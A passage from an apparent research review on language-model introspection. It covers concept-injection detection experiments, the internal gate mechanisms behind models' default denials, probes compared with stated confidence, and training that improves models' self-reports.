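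Larger models don't show this general shift. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to 20 unrelated questions in Opus 4.1, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found none on 100 factual questions in Gemma 3 27B. But questions like one about breathing underwater are very different from the detection prompt, so they can't reveal a shift that occurs only in prompts about injected thoughts.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* used controls much closer to the original prompt. At many injection layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where its reports about itself were more frequent, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate at that layer averaged a higher 53.9% across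 strengths, so these false claims can't account for all of its reports. But they show that an error curve for injections needs matching controls at every strength, because a growing tendency to say "yes" could otherwise be mistaken for improving detection.

### Comparing two injections

Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by asking Llama 3.1 8B which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. They then swapped the strengths and asked again to cancel out any preference for the first or second sentence. The boundary here is where the two strengths are equal, and the distance from it is the difference between them. For injections at the fourth layer, the model chose correctly 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6. It did worse with strengths of 3 and 5, which are closer together.

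This is one of the few results that rule out a general preference for one answer and directly show errors becoming more common near a boundary. The model also identified the one altered sentence among ten with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

However, the ability appeared only for injections in the first few layers, and accuracy was at chance for comparisons in the second half of the model. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama was at or below chance, while models with 2 to 26 billion parameters did well at their best settings. But averaged over all the layers and strengths in one set of tests, Llama 8B picked the stronger injection only 44.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

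These answers also may not be self-reports. Injecting a concept into an early layer at one sentence's tokens is almost the same as changing the text the model reads, so choosing that sentence may be more like noticing something odd in the text than observing its own internal states. Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input.

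### Detection after the injection has ended

A stronger test is to stop the injection before asking the model about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. Then they stopped the injection and asked whether one had occurred. Because the text of the first exchange was fixed in advance, the model couldn't infer the answer from its own words, and nothing was altering its activations as it processed the question. Any evidence had to come from the results of the earlier processing, which language models store to avoid processing the same text again.

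With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could access earlier activations, the injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. If we treat these averages as false-alarm and hit rates, *d′* rose from about 0.1 to about 2.2. Lowering the criterion without changing *d′* would have raised the hit rate only to about 1%, so the document made the model's reports more sensitive to the injection. Without the document, signs of the injection were present in the model's later layers but weakened before the output.

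Answers to obvious control questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors had almost no effect. But answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Some of the effect may therefore be a general response to uncertainty.

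Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. They read its answer from a layer near the end and found that it almost always identified "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". This is evidence against a wholly content-agnostic account, unless the earlier injection simply made those words more probable, an objection raised in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

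The document worked even better on Qwen2.5-72B, where the average of the accuracies on injected and control trials was 88.6%, but it lowered this average from 75.2% to 37.9% on Llama 3.3 70B. An error curve measured with one prompt therefore reflects that prompt as much as the model.

### Reports of other internal changes

The models may also fail to report changes that don't carry a concept. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations, for example by scaling them, in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and asked the models whether their computation had changed. He compared their answers with three controls: sham trials with no alteration, trials with a random change (matched in one model for its effect on the output), and the judgments of a separate, unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text. If this copy does as well as the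 altered model, the altered model's report adds nothing to what an outsider could infer.

None of the eight models detected the changes better than chance. In the largest experiment, which compared 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials in two of the models, the AUROC was 0.5007. A version of one model trained to report such changes detected all of them, so the test could register a real ability. These results don't contradict those for Opus 4.1 or Gemma 3 27B, because the models tested here were smaller and the changes had no meaning for a model to recognize.

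Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial, but it was less confident when its activations had been altered, and its confidence separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. This suggests that the effect of the alteration was too weak to meet the model's criterion for reporting it. A yes-or-no error curve for this model would show a miss at every strength and omit the information in its confidence.

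Numeric ratings can reveal such gradual responses, but they may not be specific to the state being rated. *Don't Ask* had eight models rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 while the researchers pushed the models' activations along directions associated with each state. Changing the push from one extreme to the other moved the average ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the ratings do depend on the activations. But a rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Neither this specificity nor the link between ratings and the model's state before the question improved as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

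Asking for a rating also changed the state, moving the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, as did a neutral question about the length of the previous reply. Models form these ratings only after the question arrives, so a rating that looks wrong compared with a distance measured beforehand may be fairly accurate about the state the question produced.

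## Why models deny implanted concepts by default

Gemma 3 27B often misses implanted concepts but rarely reports one that isn't there, which suggests that its criterion for answering "Yes" is far above the boundary. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced this pattern to a group of internal features that push the model towards "No" unless an injection suppresses them.

### Evidence carriers and gates

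Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activations at each token. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. In each later layer, they replaced the output of one part with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing attention outputs made little difference. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

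To see what the MLPs contribute, the researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break an MLP's computation into many features. Each feature responds to a recognizable kind of text. The researchers took the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No" as candidate "gates". The top-ranked gate normally responds to text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". Its activity is highest when there is no injection and falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector.

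Resetting the gates to their no-injection values during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect. An injection therefore seems to lead to detection mainly by removing the model's default "No", although the injections by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not change this model's answers to factual questions.

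Features that the researchers call evidence carriers suppress the gates. These carriers become more active as the injection grows, and they are most common in the layers just after it. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each with a small effect. Resetting 441,000 carriers lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, a slightly smaller drop than resetting 200 gates produced. Some carriers respond to one subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to general features of text, such as interjections.

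### Trees and monuments

Gemma detected "trees" in 97 of 100 trials and "monuments" in none. In one trial it reported "an incredibly vast and beautiful thought" about trees. The two concepts follow much the same path through the model. For one of the main gates, the strongest carriers for both concepts include a feature that responds to informal interjections and one that responds to words introducing a direct reply. The "monuments" concept also activates a feature associated with uncertainty in news reports.

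The researchers then reset all the carriers for the top-ranked gate. Across six concepts, including trees and monuments, the gate's activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. So the carriers had been suppressing the gate even for monuments, a concept the model never reported. The researchers conclude that concepts like monuments go undetected because their carriers don't suppress the gates enough.

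That explanation is incomplete. Across concepts, the top gate's activity correlates only weakly with the detection rate (−0.23), so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. A model fitted to 4,500 features from the later layers accounts for 62%, compared with 44% for a model fitted to the concept vectors. Much of the difference between trees and monuments must therefore depend on the combined activity of many features.

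### Where the default comes from

Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting an injection in 42.3% of control trials and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with injections up to strength 4. Its answers carried no information about the injection, so changing its criterion for reporting one could not have made them useful. The top gate also responded much less to injections than it did after post-training. The transcoders came from the post-trained model and may describe the earlier one less well, but the replacement tests don't depend on them, and in those tests no MLP in the earlier model had a large effect on detection.

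OLMo-3.1-32B is an open model with released versions from successive stages of training, so the researchers could look for the stage at which detection appears. After initial training, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example replies. Preference optimization then trains it to favour the better of two replies to the same request. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reported injections more often when there were none. The version produced by preference optimization was the first to detect some injections with almost no false alarms.

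The researchers also repeated the preference stage themselves with 5,000 pairs and several variations. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate at strength 4.

| Training of OLMo-3.1-32B | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (developers' version) | −11.5 |
| Preference optimization (developers' version) | +9.8 |
| Preference optimization (researchers' version) | +14.4 |
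| Same pairs, "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Same pairs, "better" and "worse" swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 |
| Preference optimization without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

The comparison between better and worse replies seems to matter more than the subject of the pairs. Pairs about mathematics alone produced a difference of +7.8 points, and multilingual pairs alone produced +14.9. A model can therefore acquire some ability to detect injections from training that has no obvious connection with its internal states. The researchers did not determine how preference optimization produces this ability. When they tried to reproduce the effect in Gemma, the difference was at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's own post-trained version.

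*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, interprets the Gemma results as a sign that models detected injections all along but had learned to deny it. This fits some of the post-trained model's behavior, but not the results from before post-training, when the model's reports didn't distinguish injections from controls at all. Post-training seems to have created much of the ability to report injections as well as the tendency to deny them.

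### Weakening the tendency to deny

The researchers suspected that when a model learns to refuse harmful requests, it also learns to deny having thoughts. They weakened this learned tendency in the post-trained Gemma and tested it at strength 2. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models improved by smaller amounts.

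In a second experiment, the researchers changed the denials more directly by training five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, the better reply said that the model has something that works like an internal state, and the worse reply denied it. Detection at strength 2 improved in all five models, and false alarms stayed near zero. The improvement depended on what the replies claimed, not just on their tone, since training the models to sound emotional produced many more false alarms and training them to sound tentative had no effect.

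The noise model can help separate a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity. With equal noise in both conditions, a detection rate of 63.8% and a false-alarm rate of 7.3% give a *d′* of about 1.8. If sensitivity was the same before the change, the earlier detection rate of 10.8% implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which could easily be measured as zero. In that case, lowering the criterion from 3.0 to 1.5 spreads above the average control reading could explain the whole improvement. But if the original false-alarm rate was 1%, *d′* was only 1.1 before the change, so sensitivity improved too. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 control trials without a false alarm.

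Even if only the criterion moved, poor sensitivity would still cause some errors. With a *d′* of 1.8, the best-placed criterion would miss about 18% of injections and raise a false alarm in about 18% of controls. The displaced criterion would cause most of the unmodified model's misses at strength 2, but some injections and controls would still be too similar for any criterion to separate.

Sensitivity also varies between concepts. At strength 4, the median detection rate is 30.0%, below the average of 38.2%. Suppose each concept has its own average reading, these averages are normally distributed, and each trial adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two figures imply that the concept averages have a standard deviation of about 1.4. On these assumptions, the model would detect about 52 concepts at least 90% of the time and miss about 46 in all 100 trials. The actual numbers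 were 55 and 63, so the approximation is reasonable but underestimates how many concepts the model never detects.

On this estimate, differences between concepts account for about two thirds of the variation in readings, and differences between trials for the rest. An error curve that combines all the concepts would be about 1.7 times as wide as the curve for a single concept. Part of the apparent margin for error at a given strength would then come from treating concepts such as trees and monuments as if they were equally far from the boundary.

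### Gate heads and router heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mechanism in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They showed each model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or made no change. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own reply as evidence.

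They studied attention heads, the units within attention that each select information from earlier tokens. In each model, they found 32 "gate heads", or 3% to 4% of all heads, that influence whether the model reports an injection. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which word the model names. The table shows how often the models named any word, right or wrong.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
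|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Injection | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Injection, gate heads reset | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| No injection, gate heads copied from an injected run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

Resetting the gate heads removed 85% to 94% of the increase that the injection caused. Giving the router heads information about the injected word did not fully restore the reports. When Zou and colleagues copied the gate heads from an injection at one word and the router heads from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%.

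These results support the idea that a separate stage controls whether a model reports an injection, even when the model has information about what changed. They don't confirm the specific gates in Gemma 3 27B, where changing attention had little effect. The difference may come from the tasks, since Zou and colleagues injected the concept only at an earlier word, and attention had to carry the evidence to where the model answers. They didn't examine MLPs or models before post-training, so their study doesn't test where the default "No" comes from. The default also isn't universal. When the digit labels were in random order, Llama named a word in 87% of runs without an injection.

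Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors produced no more reports than no injection, which is evidence against the idea that the models detect any sufficiently large disturbance. Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly. The changes that reached the gate heads differed in size by at most 22% between the two groups, but their alignment with what the heads respond to was up to 3.85 times as strong for the concepts that the models located well.

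This alignment could measure distance from the boundary better than injection strength does. A researcher could find the gate heads using one set of concepts, then measure the alignment of new concepts before asking the model for reports. If errors became rarer as alignment increased, that would support the margin account.

### A threshold set by training

In Gemma 3 27B, the carriers supply something like the reading in the noise model, and the gates help set the criterion. The top gate's activity changes gradually as an injection grows, so very weak injections leave it close to its normal level. The margin account requires this kind of similarity between neighbouring cases. But the gates must be suppressed enough to overcome the model's default "No", and post-training determined how much suppression that takes. That training probably included no injections, so nothing in it would have pushed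 the criterion close to an injection strength of zero.

The weakening signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B may be related. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues located the weakening by estimating, at each of the model's 64 layers, what it would answer if that layer were the last. The estimated probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. They also found weakening near the output in two larger models. They didn't trace the weakening to particular features, so its cause may differ from Gemma's gates.

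### Ordinary internal states

It is unclear whether models read ordinary states in the same way. Injected concepts are unusual because they are unrelated to the text. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, the added vector was also three to six times as long as the activations it changed. A mechanism that responds to such disturbances might not respond to the difference between knowing a treaty's year and almost knowing it. In Gemma 3 27B, a trained vector that greatly improved detection of injections made the model worse at recognizing text it had not written.

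Lindsey studied a more ordinary judgment by putting an unrelated word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asking whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model more often said the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Lindsey concluded that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of introspective report, so a criterion measured for injections may not apply to reports about intentions or confidence.

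Gemma made false reports about object pictures only with a reworded prompt, but InternVL3.5-8B made them with the standard prompt. With nothing injected, it reported an injected thought for every image except a plain grey one (150 of 151). The problem for this model was that ordinary associations could easily meet its criterion for reporting an injected thought.

Models also fail to report some other states that researchers can detect. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) implanted states associated with pain that changed models' behaviour and could still be read from the activations where the answer forms. Training could teach a model to name these states perfectly. Without that training, the models reported them no more often than matched controls, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A high criterion for reporting could explain this, but so could a reporting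 process that never uses the information.

Researchers could test whether the same threshold applies to ordinary states by asking Gemma 3 27B whether it knows the answers to questions with different sampled accuracies and recording the gates' activity. If the gates also set the threshold for these reports, their activity should fall as sampled accuracy rises, and resetting them should turn some correct claims of knowledge into denials.

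## Internal probes compared with stated confidence

A model's activations may contain information about its chance of being right that its stated confidence leaves out. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether the model's answer is right. If the probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's stated confidence, using them could reduce errors near the boundary without changing the model.

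### How a linear probe works

The researcher has the model answer many questions and records its activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of each question. Each question then has a list of activations *h* and a label, which is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a probability:

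P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Suppose a probe uses only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.6. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to fit the labels but doesn't change the model. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions.

The total plays the same role as the reading in the noise model. Two questions with the same sampled accuracy can produce different totals, so the probe is noisy too. It also has its own criterion, which depends on how the researcher trained it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained their probes as if right and wrong answers were equally common. If a model gets only 30% of its questions right, a probe trained this way gives a probability of 50% to a question with a 30% chance of success. This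 didn't matter for their study, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the questions, but it would look like a displaced criterion on an error curve.

### Better calibration without better ranking

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared probes with stated confidence on questions about news events. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, and two general models. Their probes combined activations from many tokens of the model's text. To measure calibration error, they grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

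| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecasting model, the probe had half the calibration error of stated confidence but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model was overconfident when it stated more than 50%. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, but those at about 75% were right only 44% of the time, so they were more likely to be wrong than right. A straight line between these two results reaches 50% accuracy at a stated confidence of about 79%, so a user could correct for the overconfidence without a probe by treating only forecasts above 79% as probably right.

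This correction is a form of rescaling, which makes each stated figure more accurate but keeps the answers in the same order. Rescaling can move a displaced criterion to the boundary, but it can't separate two questions for which the model states the same confidence, even if the model gets one right 30% of the time and the other 60%. A narrower margin for error requires better discrimination between such questions, and the forecasting model's probe did not improve it on average.

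The probe's good calibration also depended on its design. Sarfati and colleagues tried another kind of probe that discriminated about as well but was persistently overconfident.

The results for the other two models are more favourable to probes. In some cases, the model's reasoning had already stated an answer or a probability, which a probe could pick up. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these cases, the probe's advantage in AUROC was a statistically significant 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and a non-significant 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash. In the equal-noise model, the table's AUROCs for GLM-4.5-Air correspond to a rise in *d′* from about 0.7 to 1.1, which rescaling could not produce.

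A measure that better separates correct answers from incorrect ones isn't necessarily better calibrated. On competition mathematics, a probe on a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative. Yet the model's rescaled stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that rescaling the confidence of two other models reduced their calibration error without necessarily making their mistakes easier to identify. They also used probes on Qwen3.5-9B to decide whether to accept its answer or a human's, but this did not consistently beat always using whichever of the two was better overall.

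### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate a question without solving it. In Qwen2.5-7B before post-training, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

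The two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it.

The low cosine is weak evidence for this conclusion. Each layer of this model has 3,584 activations, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Probes with perpendicular weights can also give the same readings. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first will match a probe that uses only the second.

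To address this problem, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then tested how much the two sets overlapped. Removing the confidence directions from the activations left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99%. The strongest correlation between the two sets was 0.40 in one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 in most others. The sets therefore overlap somewhat, as we would expect if stated confidence is partly informative, but most of what predicts accuracy has little to do with the confidence the model states.

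Miao and Ungar also compared the difference in average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. These two directions were weakly aligned when the model only had to rate a problem, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They suggest that reasoning disrupts the model's confidence, but they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to solve the problem must have been enough to reverse the relationship.

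### How models compute stated confidence

When a model rates an answer it has already given, the rating comes from an evaluation stored just after the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traced this process in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and copied them into a run with a high-confidence answer. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised it.

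They then blocked the flow of information between tokens. Blocking the flow from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking the flow from the line break to the colon changed about 21% when the prompt was short but had no effect when it was longer, perhaps because the information could also travel through the tokens in between.

The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. That evaluation may draw on more information, but stated confidence was no better than the average token probability at identifying right answers (AUROC 0.71 compared with 0.75).

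This process can't fully explain Miao and Ungar's results, because their model rated each problem without answering it, so it had no answer to evaluate. The perpendicular directions may therefore be less relevant to ratings that a model gives after answering.

The study also found that probes could predict both correctness and confidence from activations at several tokens, including the one right after the line break, where changing the activations had no effect on the rating. An accurate probe can therefore be reading information that the model doesn't use to produce its self-report.

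### What the probe has to beat

The case for hidden knowledge depends heavily on what the probe is compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. They then scored each option in a multiple-choice question by how far its activations lay in that direction. For five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the highest-scoring option on a set of science questions was correct 10 to 32 percentage points more often than the option whose text the model gave the highest probability.

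But text probability can be a weak alternative. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, ranking by text probability chose the right option only 29% to 40% of the time, and a direction found from TruthfulQA questions scored 38 to 52 points higher. Armstrong and colleagues explain that ranking by text probability favors confident answers, which are often wrong on this test. The models might therefore express some of the same information if researchers asked differently, such as by having them choose a letter.

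The direction gave no advantage when a model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model produce five answers to each trivia question and used the direction found from science questions to pick one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% the model got by always giving its most likely answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to format, since the direction came from short answers and the model's own answers were longer and more varied.

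*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several signals from the model's output, then tested how much the hidden states added. On a task involving identifiers that might or might not exist in a database, they raised AUROC by only 0.0016 and 0.0040 in the two models. In one model, the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left little to gain. On multiple-choice questions, the increases were 0.029 and 0.060.

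A probe can also succeed by recognizing that a question is hard for almost any model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions based only on features of the prompt, such as the category of question. The probe predicted right answers 2.4 percentage points more accurately across all questions, but 2.5 points less accurately on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences are within the variation between repeated tests. The researchers point out that a model's activations must contain its decision to refuse a question, because the model makes that decision. The activations need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. Weatherson makes a similar point about knowing where to buy the best Guinness.

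Training can give a probe an advantage too. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text did, especially for less common statistics. The linear model learned typical values from the examples, but this can explain only part of its advantage, because training only on other statistics also produced better estimates than the text.

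Probes of this kind may be unable to detect some errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether that knowledge is true. When a model recalls something false, its activations largely overlap with those for right answers. A false fact that a model recalls every time could therefore make both the probe and the stated confidence wrong, even in cases far from the boundary.

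### Another model's activations

If a probe on a model's activations uses information that only that model has, it should predict the model's success better than a probe on another model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues tested this on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, using versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe used a model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer, to predict either that model's success or another's.

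Across all the questions, a model's own activations had little or no advantage. Gemma's activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also the best at predicting the other models' success. When the researchers gave the models only the names and nouns from each factual question, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance, so much of what they detected was probably how familiar the subject was.

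The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success largely by predicting another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these factual questions, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model's AUROC and a perfect score. On mathematics problems, they still had no advantage. Models therefore seem to have some private information about what they can recall, but whether they can solve a mathematics problem may depend mostly on features of the problem that other models can also detect.

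### Clear cases and close calls

None of these averages shows where a probe helps. Suppose a researcher has 800 questions far from a boundary of one half and 200 close to it, and counts how often each method places a question on the wrong side.

| Reader | Errors on 800 clear questions | Errors on 200 close questions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Probe A | 80 | 80 | 160 |
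| Probe B | 160 | 0 | 160 |

Each probe removes a third of the errors, but only probe B narrows the margin, because the errors that probe A removes are on questions that were not borderline.

AUROC is poorly suited to finding this difference because it compares each reading with a single outcome. If half the close questions have a 45% chance of success and half have 55%, even a reader that separates them perfectly has an AUROC of 0.55 on these questions. A probe could therefore remove every error near the boundary and barely change the overall AUROC.

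A direct test would compare the probe with the model's stated confidence on the same questions and measure sampled accuracy separately. The researcher would train the probe on one set of questions, rescale the probe and the stated confidence on a second, and test both on a third. The researcher would then group the test questions by how far their sampled accuracy was above or below one half, and count how often each measure fell on the wrong side of one half. A probe that narrowed the margin would make fewer errors than the rescaled stated confidence in the groups closest to one half.

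The disagreement test by Ashuach and colleagues comes close to testing the prediction in one respect. They describe the questions on which models disagree as "boundary regions", where models are less certain, and the probes did much worse on them. Inferred from the published differences, the AUROC of a model's own probe was roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on all the factual questions and 0.50 to 0.57 on those where models disagreed. However, two models can disagree because one always knows a fact and the other never does, in which case neither is near its boundary. Choosing questions on which models disagree also removes the signal from difficulty that models share, which helps probes elsewhere, so the scores would fall even if none of the questions were near a model's boundary. The study can't compare probes with stated confidence, because it didn't measure stated confidence.

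Miao and Ungar have both an accuracy probe's estimates and the models' stated confidence for the same mathematics problems. They used the probe to set a target confidence for each problem, then added a vector to the model's activations to move its stated confidence toward the target. This reduced the average gap between stated confidence and sampled accuracy from 20 to 11 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 40 to 9 in Mistral 7B, and from 37 to 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this improvement may come from rescaling, which they applied to the probe's estimates but not to the original stated confidence. They report only averages over all problems, so the gains could come mainly from problems that the models almost always fail.

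The accuracy probe's margin is probably wide. Suppose sampled accuracy averages 50% across questions, with a standard deviation of 35 points, and the probe explains 55% of the variation. If its errors are normally distributed, the noise in its readings has a standard deviation of 35 × √(0.45 / 0.55), or about 32 points. The probe would then put a question with a sampled accuracy of 60% on the wrong side of 50% in 38% of cases. For a question with a sampled accuracy of 80%, it would still be wrong 17% of the time.

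## What training changes in self-reports

Training, unlike probing, changes the model's own reports. It can make them more accurate in two ways, which we can tell apart by plotting the share of "yes" answers against the underlying quantity. A steeper curve means that the model separates similar cases better, so training has narrowed the margin for error. If the midpoint moves but the slope stays the same, training has moved the criterion for answering "yes", and the model confuses similar cases as easily as before.

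Suppose a model reports whether it would answer a question correctly at least half the time. A test has equal numbers of questions with sampled accuracies of 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. The model's readings of its own accuracy have a spread of 20 percentage points, and it reports "yes" only when a reading is above 75%. The table shows its errors at each sampled accuracy before training and after three possible kinds of training.

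| Effect of training | Errors at 30% | Errors at 45% | Errors at 55% | Errors at 70% | Correct reports overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 7% | 84% | 60% | 62% |
| Criterion moves to 50% | 16% | 40% | 40% | 16% | 72% |
| Spread halves to 10 points | 0% | 0.1% | 98% | 69% | 58% |
| Both | 2% | 31% | 31% | 2% | 83% |

Moving the criterion alone raises overall accuracy by ten points, even though the readings are as noisy as before. Halving the noise alone lowers accuracy because the criterion is still in the wrong place.

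AUROC and *d′* are more informative than accuracy because moving the criterion changes neither of them in the noise model. But a rise in either measure doesn't prove that the margin has narrowed. As with a probe, the improvement may be only in clear cases, not close calls. Training can also change the underlying state, for example by teaching the model more facts. None of the studies below tests whether training narrows a margin or moves a criterion, so applying this distinction to their results goes beyond their analyses.

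### Training models to report injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report injected concepts. They gave each model an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and trained it on 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16, then tested the models on 121 new concepts at strengths from 1 to 8. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. Llama 3 8B improved only from 8.1% to 43.3%. No trained model reported an injection in trials without one.

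With no false alarms, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from moving the criterion. The test had only 125 clean trials, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%. Even at that rate, Qwen's *d′* after training would be about 3.7. If training only moved the criterion, *d′* must have been about 3.7 before training too. The false-alarm rate would then have been about one in five million, which no practical number of trials could distinguish from zero.

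The effect of injection strength is better evidence. After training, Gemma 2 9B detected no injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Before training, it detected none of the test injections, even at strength 8. If its detection rate had risen just as steeply with strength before training, training must have lowered its criterion from a strength of nearly 10 or more to about 0.9. It seems more likely that the model's answer barely depended on the injection before training and that training strengthened this dependence, which would be narrowing.

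Measurements inside Gemma support this interpretation. In the trained model, the effects of different injected concepts gradually turn, layer by layer, towards a shared direction that leads to a "yes". The untrained model also transforms injections in a regular way, but into a direction that does not trigger the trained model's report. Training therefore seems to have connected information already in the model to the answer. To confirm this, we would need the untrained model's probability of "yes" at each injection strength, which could rise with strength even while "no" remained more likely.

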